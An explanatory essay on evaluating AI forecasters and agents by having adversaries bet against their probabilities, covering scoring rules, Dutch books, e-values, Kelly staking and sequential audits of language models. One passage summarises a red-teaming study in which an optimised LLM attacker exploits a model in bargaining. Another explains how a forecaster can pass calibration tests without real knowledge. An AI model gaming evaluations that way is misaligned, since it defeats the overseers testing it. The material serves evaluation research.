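# Testing AI judgement by letting adversaries bet against it

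## How a bet puts a price on a forecasting error

An AI forecaster gives each event a probability, and an AI agent acting for someone accepts some offers and refuses others. One way to test either is to treat its output as an offer and let an informed opponent, the counterparty, take the other side. If the probability is wrong, a counterparty who knows better can expect to profit, and the profit measures the error.

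The scheme combines several older traditions. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, writing in the 1920s and 1930s, defined degrees of belief through bets. Meteorologists and statisticians worked out rules for scoring forecasts against outcomes. Economists designed markets whose prices serve as forecasts. People who test the security of AI systems contributed red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weak points.

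### Contracts and odds

The basic instrument is a contract that pays 1 if a stated event happens and 0 if it does not. If a contract on rain tomorrow costs 0.70, the buyer gains 0.30 if it rains and loses 0.70 if it doesn't. Someone who gives rain a 70% chance has an expected profit of 0.7 × 0.30 − 0.3 × 0.70 = 0, and so has no reason to prefer buying to selling. For this reason, *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) treats the contract's price as the market's probability for the event.

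In de Finetti's analysis, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* presents it, a person's degree of belief in an event is the price at which they would either buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the event happens. The willingness to take either side matters because someone who must name a price before learning whether they will buy or sell should name one that favours neither side. The entry also lists difficulties with this analysis, including that people can refuse to bet, that they may demand more as sellers than they would pay as buyers, and that a dollar means more to a poor person than to a billionaire. These difficulties probably matter less in a test of software, because the examiner can require a price and count the winnings in points.

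*Right Decisions from Wrong Predictions* (2020) applies the idea to machine-learning forecasters. A forecaster that gives a probability should accept any bet that would not lose money on average if that probability were correct. If it can estimate the probability only to within some margin, it may build that margin into its prices. For example, if its forecast is 0.70 give or take 0.05, it would offer to buy at 0.65 and sell at 0.75.

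In a test by betting, the AI system states its odds, the counterparty chooses a side and a stake, and the bet settles. Philosophers call this forced betting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes it as a situation where one party must post odds and an opponent dictates the size and direction of the bets. In *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023), the statistician Glenn Shafer casts it as a game with three players, in which Forecaster announces probabilities, Skeptic bets against them on either side, and Reality announces what happened.

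### One error, measured by a bet and by a score

Suppose an AI system assigns a probability of 0.70 to an event whose true probability is 0.50. A counterparty who knows the true probability sells the system a contract for 0.70 that pays 1 if the event happens. The counterparty loses 0.30 if the event happens and gains 0.70 if it doesn't. Since each outcome is equally likely, its average gain is 0.20, which equals the gap between the stated and true probabilities.

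An examiner could instead grade the forecast with the Brier score, the mean squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.70 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, so it averages 0.29 in the example, where the event has a 50% chance. A forecast of 0.50 scores 0.25 either way, so the error raises the AI system's expected score by 0.04. If the counterparty stakes in proportion to the gap between 0.70 and 0.50, selling 0.2 contracts rather than a whole one, its expected profit is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, equal to the increase in the Brier score.

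The match is general. If *p* is the stated probability and *t* the true one,

expected Brier score = *t*(1 − *t*) + (*p* − *t*)²

*Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, gives *t*(1 − *t*) as the minimum expected score, reached only when the forecast *p* equals the true probability *t*. Any other forecast adds (*p* − *t*)² to the expected score. This excess is also the expected profit of a counterparty who stakes *p* − *t*.

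A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the probability it believes. The Brier score is proper because honesty minimises its expected value. The plain distance between forecast and outcome is not a proper rule. Under that rule, someone who believed 0.70 would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.70 but only 0.30 for reporting 1, and would do better to exaggerate. The logarithmic score, which takes the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, is also proper.

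In practice the counterparty does not know the true chance and bets on an estimate of its own, *r*. Gu and colleagues proved a theorem that covers this case for every proper scoring rule. For the Brier score and a single contract it reduces to

2(*p* − *r*)(*p* − *t*) = [(*p* − *t*)² − (*r* − *t*)²] + (*p* − *r*)²

The left side is the expected profit of a counterparty who sells 2(*p* − *r*) contracts at the AI system's price, or buys them if the number is negative. The expression in square brackets is the counterparty's advantage in accuracy, and the last term measures how far the two forecasts disagree. Gu and colleagues bet on the event and on its opposite at once, which doubles every term and brings the worked example to 0.16. Because the last term is never negative, a counterparty with the better forecast always expects a profit, as long as its own trades do not move the price too far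 against it.

A bettor can profit even when their forecast is further from the truth than the price is. Gu and colleagues give the example of a contract priced at 0.50 on an event with a true probability of 0.60. A bettor who believes the probability is 0.90 is further off than the price, but still makes money on average by paying 0.50 for a contract worth 0.60. A profit is therefore stronger evidence that the price was wrong than that the bettor forecasts well.

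Profit and accuracy match exactly under a market scoring rule, which the economist Robin Hanson introduced. The rule is an automated trader that always quotes a price and moves it by a fixed formula as people trade. With the formula that corresponds to the Brier score, a counterparty who sells 0.4 contracts pushes the price down from 0.70 to 0.50 and receives an average of 0.60 per contract. The expected payout on each contract is 0.50, so the counterparty's expected gain is 0.4 × 0.10, which is again 0.04.

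The Brier score can also be read as a sum of losses from bad decisions. Many people, such as doctors deciding whether to treat a patient or investors deciding whether to invest, act on a forecast only if the probability reaches some threshold. *Learning Against Nature* (2026) cites a theorem by the statistician Mark Schervish that any proper scoring rule is equivalent to a portfolio of such yes-or-no decisions. A forecast of 0.70 in place of 0.50 misleads only the people whose thresholds lie between those two numbers. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) use a model in which acting needlessly causes a loss of *c*, where *c* is the threshold, and failing to act when action was needed causes a loss of 1 − *c*. A misled person then loses *c* − 0.50 on average. These losses add up to 0.02 across the thresholds between 0.50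 and 0.70. The Brier score gives every threshold a weight of 2, according to *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), so the total is again 0.04. The logarithmic score puts more weight on thresholds near 0 and 1, so it penalises errors about rare events more heavily.

Betting adds an opponent who chooses which questions to bet on. Suppose an AI system answers 100 questions, and its probabilities are exactly right on 98 and 0.2 too high on two. Its average excess Brier score is 0.0008, too small to notice in most comparisons. A counterparty who has found the two errors ignores the rest and sells as many contracts on those two questions as the rules allow. If the rules also let it propose questions, it can look for errors that no examiner thought to test.

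### What the counterparty has to know

An exploitable error is one from which a counterparty can expect to profit. Of these errors, contradictions take the least knowledge to find. A supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Bayesian epistemology gives a minimal example, in which someone assigns 0.51 to a claim and 0.51 to its negation. That person will pay 0.51 for each of two contracts, one that pays 1 if the claim is true and one that pays 1 if it is false, and so loses 0.02 either way. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book, and constructing one takes only logic. Vovk (2023) remarks in *Logic of subjective probability* that coherence, or freedom from contradiction, does not by itself connect forecasts with reality. For example, a system that gives snow in Cairo a chance of 0.99 every day, and no snow 0.01, is coherent but badly wrong.

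A counterparty needs the forecaster's track record to exploit poor calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability it uses. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, consider a weather forecaster whose "70%" days are rainy only 40% of the time. A counterparty who has kept count can sell rain contracts at 0.70 and gain 0.30 on each, on average, while the pattern lasts. The forecaster can use the same record to correct its forecasts. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) suggests that a gambler whose 20% events occur 15% of the time should say 15% in future. Foster and Hart proved that, even without a stable pattern, replacing each forecast with the past frequency of rain on days with that same forecast removes, in the long run, the whole part of the Brier score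 that comes from miscalibration.

Information that a forecaster has missed is harder to find, because the counterparty must know something about the event itself. Foster and Hart illustrate this with weather that alternates daily between rain and sun. A forecaster who says 50% every day is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25, while one who has noticed the pattern scores 0. A counterparty who has also noticed it can buy from the first forecaster before every wet day, sell to them before every dry one, and make 0.50 a day. The forecaster could not detect this weakness from their calibration record. Anyone who quotes prices to all comers runs this risk, which economists call adverse selection. A failed attack is also limited evidence of good forecasting, because the counterparty may have known too little. In Shafer's account, the test shows whether forecasts are good "relative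 to the knowledge and skill of whoever is doing the testing".

### How a bet settles

Settlement is the step that decides who won a bet. Most bets settle by the outcome. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tests teams of AI agents on prediction-market questions, partly because an external source records the result and no judge or evaluator can influence it. However, settling this way means waiting for the outcome, and some claims never produce one.

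An examiner can use logic alone to settle a bet against contradictory forecasts. In the 0.51 example, the examiner can compute the loss immediately without knowing whether the claim is true, even for events decades away.

A judge's verdict may be the only way to settle questions such as whether a piece of advice was sound. Debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a weaker judge decides, uses this method. Relying on a judge extends the test to questions that neither time nor logic will resolve, but the judge's mistakes then affect the result.

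### From probabilities to decisions

A counterparty can exploit an AI system that never states a probability, because accepting a deal is also a bet that the deal is worth more than refusing it. *Profit is the Red Team* (Wang, Politi and colleagues, 2026) tests AI systems this way in four simple economic games: bargaining, an auction, a trade and a joint contribution to a public project. The attacker is itself a language model. A search procedure varies the attacker's instructions, plays each variant against the system under test, and keeps the variants that earn the most. The only feedback is profit, which the rules of the game determine, so the test needs neither a judge nor a list of known attacks.

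In the bargaining game, two players divide 100 units. Each has a private cost of 30, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. Against GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the attacker earned 20.5 units on average before the search and 65 after it. To earn 65 after its own cost, the attacker must take 95 of the 100 units, which leaves the model with 5. The model therefore lost 25 on a deal it could have refused without losing anything.

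An adversary can also exploit predictable choices. In matching pennies, two players each pick one of two options. One player wins if the picks match and the other wins if they differ, so a player whose habits are known will lose. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) used half of each model's choices to work out an opponent's best reply, then measured that reply's payoff on the other half. Across six models, knowing a model's habits raised the opponent's payoff by 15.9% to 56.2% of what it would earn if both sides played optimally. When the models had access to a randomiser, the largest gain fell to 13.7%.

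### Static and live benchmarks

The usual alternative to a counterparty is a benchmark. A static benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, scored the same way for every system. *Hindcast* (2026), for example, replays an archive of resolved prediction markets and asks each model for the probability it would have assigned the day before each market closed. A live benchmark is a regularly renewed set of questions whose answers are unknown when the system responds.

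Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, regard unresolved questions as the gold standard, but note that waiting for the answers can take months or years. Testing models on questions that have already been resolved is quicker, but it leaks information about what happened later. They give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A model that knows it is being tested in 2025 on a resolved question can work out that the answer is no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026.

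A live benchmark can work without betting. Foresight Arena scores its agents by the Brier rule, whereas *Prediction Arena* (2026) has models trade on live markets with real capital.

### Four positions

Researchers disagree about which parts of this betting setup a good test needs. Shafer and Vovk would judge a forecaster by a sceptic's winnings. The sceptic starts with one unit of capital and never risks more than that, and the more the capital grows, the more the forecaster is discredited. A narrower test uses only bets that exploit a forecaster's contradictions, so it doesn't need outcomes. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) takes this approach, using an adversary that searches for bets that language models are sure to lose. Advocates of debate replace the stake with an argument before a judge, to address questions that no market could settle.

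Others would use a scoring rule on a set of questions, with no opponent. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) gives each model only the market question, compares its Brier score with a forecaster who knows only the base rate, and compares pairs of models on the questions both answered. Foresight Arena gives a reason for this approach. A trader can raise its profit by betting heavily on near-certain events, however good or bad its forecasts are, but it can't improve its expected Brier score by misstating its beliefs.

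## The case for judging a forecaster by what a sceptic can win

A common way to test a probability forecast is to choose in advance a result that the forecast makes very unlikely, and to reject the forecast if that result occurs. The French mathematician Jean Ville recast this kind of test as a bet in 1939, and Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk have since developed the idea into a general theory of probability. In their view, a sceptic discredits a forecaster by betting at the forecaster's own odds and multiplying their money without risking more than they started with. Shafer points out that the older test is a special case. If a forecaster gives an event a 5% chance, a sceptic can stake everything on it and will have 20 times as much money if it happens.

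### The sceptic's game

Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, in *Defensive Forecasting* (2005), set out a game in which the sceptic starts with a capital of 1 and each round has four moves:

1. Reality reveals any background information, such as today's weather map.
2. The forecaster states a probability *p*ₙ that the event will happen.
3. The sceptic buys *s*ₙ contracts at that price, or sells them if *s*ₙ is negative.
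4. Reality reveals the outcome *y*ₙ, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

The sceptic's capital then changes from *K*ₙ₋₁ to

*K*ₙ = *K*ₙ₋₁ + *s*ₙ(*y*ₙ − *p*ₙ)

The sceptic must choose stakes that keep this capital from falling below zero whatever happens. With a capital of 1 and a price of 0.60, for example, the sceptic can buy up to 1.67 contracts, which costs the whole capital, or sell up to 2.5, since each contract sold loses 0.40 if the event happens.

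The limit rules out doubling the stake after every loss. A gambler who does this with unlimited credit is almost certain to come out ahead eventually, even at fair odds, so coming out ahead would prove nothing. Shafer adds two bookkeeping rules. A sceptic who makes several separate attempts against the same forecaster must add up the money from all of them, rather than report only the successes. The sceptic must also count only the capital that remains at the end, because "you do not have the money if you kept betting and lost it".

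### Why a twentyfold gain is evidence

Suppose each event has exactly the stated probability given everything the sceptic knows. The expected gain on each bet is then *s*ₙ(*p*ₙ − *p*ₙ) = 0, whatever the stake, so no betting strategy can raise the sceptic's expected capital above the initial 1.

Suppose the sceptic stops as soon as the capital reaches 20, and the chance of ever reaching it is *q*. The cases where the capital reaches 20 contribute at least 20*q* to the expected capital, and the other cases cannot reduce it because the capital never falls below zero. The expected capital is at most 1, so *q* is at most 1/20. By the same argument, if the odds are right, the chance of ever multiplying the capital *C*-fold is at most 1/*C*, even over an unlimited number of rounds. Statisticians call this Ville's inequality.

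In the other direction, Ville proved that if the forecaster's probabilities give a pattern of outcomes a chance below 1 in 20, some betting strategy multiplies the sceptic's capital more than 20-fold whenever that pattern occurs. Vovk and colleagues conclude that bets can express every conventional test of a set of probabilities, so a tester loses nothing in principle by betting. In practice, the hard part is guessing which pattern to bet on, and the theorem does not help with that.

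### Stopping or continuing at will

Conventional tests usually require the tester to fix the number of observations in advance. The usual measure of evidence is the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the hypothesis is true. Someone who recalculates an ordinary p-value after each new observation, and stops only when it is low enough to reject the hypothesis, will eventually reject even a true one.

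Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, describe a well-known psychology experiment on "power posing" in which the team ran subjects in batches and checked the effect along the way. The lead author later disavowed the conclusion, partly for that reason. In an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists, 56% admitted to looking at their results before deciding whether to collect more data.

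Ville's inequality covers the whole run of bets at once, so a sceptic can check the capital after every round and stop when it reaches 20. Shafer distinguishes this from the greater freedom to continue in ways nobody planned. For example, an examiner might look at an AI system's first hundred forecasts, suspect a weakness on election questions, and bet the remaining capital on those. The rules of the game allow this, since the sceptic may choose each bet in the light of everything so far, as long as they risk only the money they have left. Shafer considers it careless to credit Ville's inequality with this permission, because the inequality concerns probabilities and a betting strategy specified in advance.

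A sceptic whose capital reached 20 and then fell to 2 has less to report. If the odds were correct, the capital had at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, and Shafer expects most statisticians would let the sceptic report that peak as a p-value of 0.05. But as a measure of the money won from the forecaster, the result is the final capital of 2.

### E-values

Statisticians express the same evidence as an e-value, the observed value of a quantity that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. The final capital of a sceptic who started with 1 is an e-value, and an e-value of 20 is enough to reject the hypothesis at the 5% level.

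E-values are easy to combine. If one sceptic turns 1 into 4, and another then bets on later events and turns 1 into 5, the combined e-value is 4 × 5 = 20, because the second sceptic could have started with the first one's winnings. If both bet on the same events, the examiner can average their results to get 4.5, which is what someone would have ended up with by splitting their money equally between the two strategies.

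*Axioms for validity* (Koning, 2026) shows that tossing a coin to choose between two invalid p-values can produce a valid one. In its example, when the hypothesis is true, one p-value has a 2% chance of being 0.01 or less, and the other has an 8% chance of being 0.05 or less. Both are invalid because they raise false alarms too often, but reporting one or the other by coin toss is valid. By contrast, a coin toss between two invalid e-values always gives another invalid e-value. Koning proves that only e-values combine this kind of consistency with two other properties: they agree with conventional tests at fixed significance levels, and they depend only on how often each result occurs.

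Multiplying e-values requires one bet to settle before the sceptic makes the next, which is awkward for long-range forecasts. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) multiplies e-values for forecasts one period ahead, and the tester may stop at any time. At longer horizons the forecasts overlap, and the study's method of combining them lacks the same guarantee. An examiner who asks an AI system about events many months away would have the same difficulty.

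### How fast the capital can grow

Suppose a forecaster repeatedly gives events a probability of 0.60 when the true probability is 0.70. The sceptic knows this and stakes a share *f* of their capital on "yes" each time. If the event happens, a contract that costs 0.60 gains 0.40, or two thirds of the stake, which multiplies the sceptic's capital by 1 + 2*f*/3. If it doesn't, the sceptic loses the stake, which multiplies their capital by 1 − *f*.

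Because the capital multiplies from one bet to the next, its logarithm adds up, and the average change in the logarithm determines long-run growth. That average is

0.7 ln(1 + 2*f*/3) + 0.3 ln(1 − *f*)

which is largest at *f* = 0.25. This is the Kelly stake, named after John Kelly, who proposed the rule in 1956. For a true probability *t* above the price *p*, the general formula is (*t* − *p*)/(1 − *p*). Other stakes do worse:

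| Share of capital staked | Multiplier if "yes" | Multiplier if "no" | Average log growth per bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 1.083 | 0.875 | 0.0160 |
| 25% | 1.167 | 0.750 | 0.0216 |
| 50% | 1.333 | 0.500 | −0.0066 |
| 100% | 1.667 | 0 | ruin at the first "no" |

Staking everything on each bet gives the highest expected capital, but it leaves the sceptic with less than a 3% chance of having any money after ten bets. Ramdas and colleagues call this "betting the farm", and note that once a sceptic is bankrupt, their capital cannot reflect later evidence, however strong.

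With the Kelly stake, the natural log of the sceptic's capital grows by an average of 0.0216 a bet. A 20-fold gain therefore takes about 139 bets, since ln 20 is about 3.00. Individual runs vary widely with luck, and after 139 bets the sceptic will have between about 2 and 220 times the starting capital roughly two thirds of the time.

### Relative entropy and the logarithmic score

At the 25% stake, a "yes" multiplies the capital by 0.70/0.60 and a "no" multiplies it by 0.30/0.40. Each multiplier is the true probability of what happened divided by the stated probability. The average log growth is therefore

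*D*(*t*, *p*) = *t* ln(*t*/*p*) + (1 − *t*) ln((1 − *t*)/(1 − *p*))

This quantity is the relative entropy between the true and stated probabilities. It is zero when they agree and positive otherwise.

No other stake gives a higher growth rate. Every bet is fair at the forecaster's odds, so its two multipliers must average 1 when weighted by *p* and 1 − *p*. Any such pair has the form *q*/*p* and (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*) for some probability *q*, so every stake is the Kelly stake for some belief *q*. The growth rate is then *D*(*t*, *p*) − *D*(*t*, *q*), which is largest when *q* equals *t*.

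The same multipliers connect betting to the logarithmic score. If the sceptic stakes according to a belief *q*, each round changes the log of their capital by the log of the probability they gave to what happened, minus the log of the forecaster's probability. The total change is therefore the sceptic's lead over the forecaster in logarithmic score, for every sequence of outcomes and not just on average. With natural logarithms, a 20-fold gain is a lead of about 3.00.

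A Kelly bettor needs to be more accurate than the forecaster to profit in the long run, whereas someone trading a single contract can profit from a worse forecast that errs in the right direction. Suppose the true probability is 0.70, the forecaster says 0.60 and the sceptic believes 0.80. The sceptic is right that the price is too low, but the Kelly rule has them stake half their money, and they lose in the long run. Gu and colleagues found that returns from Kelly staking vary especially widely, and explain that the rule treats a bettor's estimated disagreement with the market as a real advantage. A cautious sceptic can stake less. If the sceptic correctly believes the probability is 0.70, half the Kelly stake still gives nearly three quarters of the growth.

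Relative entropy also determines how long a test must run. If the forecaster gives a probability of 0.60 and the true one is 0.65, the sceptic needs about 566 bets for a 20-fold gain at the average rate, four times as many as when the gap was twice as large. Errors about rare events take fewer bets to expose. For example, about 43 are enough if the stated probability is 0.05 and the true one is 0.15. An examiner with only a few hundred settled questions is therefore unlikely to catch small errors near the middle of the scale, unless the sceptic can find the questions where the errors are larger.

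### Passing a test without any knowledge

The main theoretical objection is that a forecaster can pass a calibration test without knowing anything about the events. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who chooses forecasts partly at random can be almost certain of becoming calibrated in the long run, on any sequence of outcomes.

The proof treats forecasting as a game against Nature, which chooses the weather. In *Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (2011) present a version in which the forecaster may name only the probabilities 0, 1/*k*, 2/*k* and so on up to 1, and loses more the worse their calibration. If Nature had to reveal its method first, including any randomness in it, the forecaster could work out each day's chance of rain and round it to the nearest permitted value. Their calibration error would then be small over many days. By the minimax theorem, in a finite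 game where one side's loss is the other's gain, a player who may randomise can guarantee as good an average result without seeing the opponent's method as after seeing it. Some randomised forecasting rule must therefore keep the calibration error small whatever Nature does.

The randomness matters because an adversary who can predict the next forecast can make any forecaster fail. The statistician Philip Dawid described an adversary who makes it rain whenever the forecast is below 0.50 and keeps it dry otherwise.

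Alvaro Sandroni extended the result far beyond calibration. According to Foster and Vohra's review, it covers any test that ends after a finite number of rounds and is very likely to pass a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. An ignorant forecaster who knows how such a test works can pass it just as reliably. A betting test with a fixed strategy and a time limit is one of these tests. If a forecaster fails when the strategy makes a 20-fold gain within 1,000 rounds, Ville's inequality guarantees that correct forecasts pass at least 95% of the time, and Sandroni's theorem implies that an ignorant forecaster who knows the strategy can do the same.

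### Defensive forecasting

Vovk and colleagues proved a more direct result for betting, and their forecaster doesn't need to randomise. Suppose that before each forecast the sceptic announces a rule *S*(*p*), the number of contracts they will buy if the forecaster names the probability *p*. The rule must be continuous, so that a tiny change in the forecast never causes a jump in the stake. The forecaster can then prevent the sceptic's capital from ever rising:

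- If *S*(*p*) is zero for some *p*, the forecaster names that *p*, and the sceptic makes no bet.
- If *S*(*p*) is positive for every *p*, the forecaster says 1. The sceptic pays 1 for contracts that pay at most 1, and cannot gain.
- If *S*(*p*) is negative for every *p*, the forecaster says 0. The sceptic sells for nothing contracts that may cost them 1, and again cannot gain.

The intermediate value theorem guarantees that one of these cases applies, because a continuous function cannot pass from positive to negative without crossing zero. *Predictions as statements and decisions* gives a version for outcomes more general than yes or no. In both versions the sceptic may reveal the strategy one round at a time.

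What the forecaster achieves depends on the strategy they are defending against. Perdomo and Recht (2025), in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, begin with a test that compares only the average forecast with the average outcome. The defensive forecaster repeats the previous outcome as the next forecast, which keeps the two averages within 1/*T* of each other after *T* rounds. If rain and sun alternate, this forecaster does almost perfectly on the test despite being wrong every day from the second onwards. A sceptic who noticed the alternation could take all their money by betting against them.

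The method also produces sensible forecasts against a broader set of strategies. Vovk and colleagues defended against many small bets across the whole range of probabilities, each designed to detect poor calibration near one value. On 1,000 random bits, the forecasts were almost indistinguishable from those of a standard rule based on the running frequency of ones. They fell fairly quickly during the 1,000 zeros that followed, then rose again during the next 1,000 ones, with a pause around 0.50.

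Perdomo and Recht describe all this as correcting past mistakes rather than foreseeing anything. Their argument weakens the claim that surviving a sceptic's bets demonstrates insight. Survival still has some value, because a forecaster who survives many different betting strategies has avoided every pattern of error that those strategies would exploit.

### What private information restores

A defensive forecaster needs to see how the sceptic's stake will vary with the forecast. If a sceptic who believes 0.70 announces that they will buy 0.70 − *p* contracts, they reveal the information they meant to bet on, and the forecaster says 0.70. A test can avoid this problem by requiring the AI system to state its odds first.

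Keeping the strategy secret may not be enough. Foster and Vohra observe that a forecaster can treat a secret test as a random choice among known ones. Suppose the sceptic secretly picks one continuous strategy from ten that the forecaster knows. The average of the ten is also continuous, so the forecaster can defend against it and keep the sceptic's expected capital from rising above 1. Secrecy protects the test only to the extent that the forecaster cannot list the possible strategies or work out their average.

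Private information gives the sceptic a more secure advantage. Suppose a daily coin toss that only the sceptic sees decides whether the chance of rain is 0.90 or 0.10. The forecaster's best answer is 0.50, which is perfectly calibrated. The sceptic stakes 80% of their capital on the likelier outcome each day, for an average log growth of 0.368 a day, which would multiply their capital by 20 in about eight days. The forecaster has no defence, because the sceptic's stake depends on a coin toss the forecaster cannot see.

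In *Bet on Features*, Antonov, Pibernik and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in forecasts from Chronos-2, a popular AI model for predicting time series. They asked it for sales levels that a shop should stay below with a given probability, such as 70%, and bet against these forecasts using data from the Rossmann drugstore chain. For levels near the middle of the range, sceptics who saw only how often past sales had fallen below the forecast rarely made a 20-fold gain. Sceptics who also knew about promotions, or which days were Saturdays, exposed errors that the others missed. Antonov and colleagues also proved that a poorly informed sceptic raises no more false alarms than a well-informed one, but may have no chance of finding such errors.

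A rival forecaster can supply the missing information. Foster and Vohra's review describes a test by Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart that checks whether each forecaster stays calibrated on the occasions when the others make a particular prediction. An ignorant forecaster cannot reliably pass if another forecaster in the test knows the true probabilities. But Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni showed that if all the forecasters are ignorant, they can independently produce false forecasts that pass whatever happens.

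Limited computing power also restricts what an ignorant forecaster can do. Lance Fortnow and Vohra designed a test in which the outcomes spell out a large number followed by its factors. The test is quick to run because checking a factorisation is easy. To pass it without knowledge, a forecaster would have to find the factors, and no efficient method for doing this on ordinary computers is publicly known. A forecaster may therefore need far more computation to fool a test than the examiner needs to run it.

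Giving up continuity helps the sceptic less than it might seem to. A sceptic who buys below 0.50 and sells at 0.50 or above will bet at every forecast. Vovk and colleagues answer that a defensive forecaster can stay so close to 0.50 that nobody measuring the forecasts with limited precision could detect the fault, and that adding a little randomness to the forecasts avoids the problem entirely.

The objection also applies to scoring rules. As Foster and Vohra explain, a logarithmic score can compare two forecasters, but to judge one forecaster alone, the examiner would have to know the best possible score for those events. A sceptic with real information about the events provides a second forecast to compare with the first.

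### Betting tests on language models

Researchers have begun to use betting tests on language models, mainly to reduce the cost of checking answers. In most of this work, the sceptic bets against a claim about the model, such as that it answers at least 83% of questions correctly, rather than against probabilities the model has stated. Each graded answer settles one bet.

An early example, *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024), tests whether a model's behaviour has shifted from that of a baseline model. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) uses betting to decide whether to accept an update. It combines predicted grades with a limited number of real ones, and ends a test once the capital reaches the required multiple. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) uses the same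 threshold to rank models.

Betting can also estimate a model's accuracy. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) bets against each possible value of the accuracy, so that capital grows quickly when the value is wrong and stays limited when it is right. The method chooses which questions to ask, but if some have only a tiny chance of selection, the sceptic must make smaller bets to avoid bankruptcy.

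Two 2025 studies address automated grading. *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* tests whether a system's average loss is below a set limit, and describes a gambler who divides their wealth among several betting strategies. *E-valuator* is for AI agents, which act in many steps. A second model scores the agent's progress, and a sequential test uses the scores to flag runs that are likely to fail, while limiting how often it flags successful ones.

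*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) is the study that comes closest to having an adversary choose where to bet. Its auditor bets against the claim that an AI system performs acceptably on every group of cases that makes up at least 5% of the total. After each result, the auditor updates its estimate of where the system is weak and uses that estimate to choose the next case.

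They applied the method to a language-model system that extracts facts about patients' circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but its accuracy ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The auditor did not know the categories, yet it learned to concentrate on the ones with low accuracy. If the required accuracy is 83%, a bet on a category where the true accuracy is 58% can multiply the auditor's capital by about 2.5 for each wrong answer and by 0.7 for each right one, so a 20-fold gain takes about 17 cases.

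Zhou and colleagues planted a weakness in chemistry in a system and simulated audits of it using difficult science questions. An auditor who knew where to look could expose the weakness in as few as 15 to 25 cases, but auditors who followed a fixed sampling plan often passed the system. The researchers proved that a pass implies good performance in every area only if the auditor is sure to eventually find a weakness if one exists. They also proved that no valid test can usefully declare a pass until the auditor has used up an agreed number of attempts, because an auditor who is still learning might find a fault on the next attempt.

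## The case for betting only on contradictions

A counterparty can search an AI system's answers to logically related questions only for Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a profit whatever happens. Unlike a sceptic who bets on outcomes, this counterparty does not need information about the events or have to wait for them to happen. Because the profit does not depend on luck, it is always evidence of a fault in the forecasts. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, recommends the method for evaluating language models, partly because it also needs no human feedback.

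### De Finetti's theorem

Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that a finite set of stated probabilities is free of Dutch books if and only if some probability distribution over the possible outcomes agrees with all of them. If such a distribution exists, every bet at the stated odds has an expected profit of zero under it, so no combination of bets can make money in every outcome.

The other direction matters more to an examiner. If the forecasts contradict each other, even indirectly, some set of bets exploits the contradiction. An examiner who finds that the best possible set of bets earns nothing has therefore checked everything that the rules of probability imply about those forecasts. Andrews presents this as the advantage over benchmarks that test a few selected rules.

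### Finding the largest guaranteed profit

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, compute the best set of bets as follows. They first divide the possible outcomes into the finest cases that the events distinguish, called atoms. The counterparty then chooses a stake *b*ᵢ for each event, which is the number of contracts to buy at the stated probability *p*ᵢ, or to sell if *b*ᵢ is negative. In atom *j* the counterparty's profit is

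Σᵢ *b*ᵢ(*M*ᵢⱼ − *p*ᵢ)

where *M*ᵢⱼ is 1 if event *i* happens in atom *j* and 0 if it doesn't. The counterparty looks for the stakes that make this profit as large as possible in the worst atom. The stakes, ignoring their signs, may add up to at most 1, because otherwise the counterparty could enlarge any Dutch book without limit. This is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. The answer, which Andrews and Sarkar call the arbitrage profit, is zero exactly when the forecasts are coherent.

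In one example, a model forecasts a share's return the next day, measured in standard deviations. It assigns a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, and 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1. It assigns 0.8167 to the whole range from −1 to 1, although the two halves add up to only 0.7833. The counterparty buys a third of a contract on each half for a total of 0.2611, and sells a third of a contract on the whole range for 0.2722. If the return lands in the range, one of the purchased contracts pays exactly what the counterparty owes on the sold one. If it lands outside, no contract pays. Either way, the counterparty keeps about 0.011.

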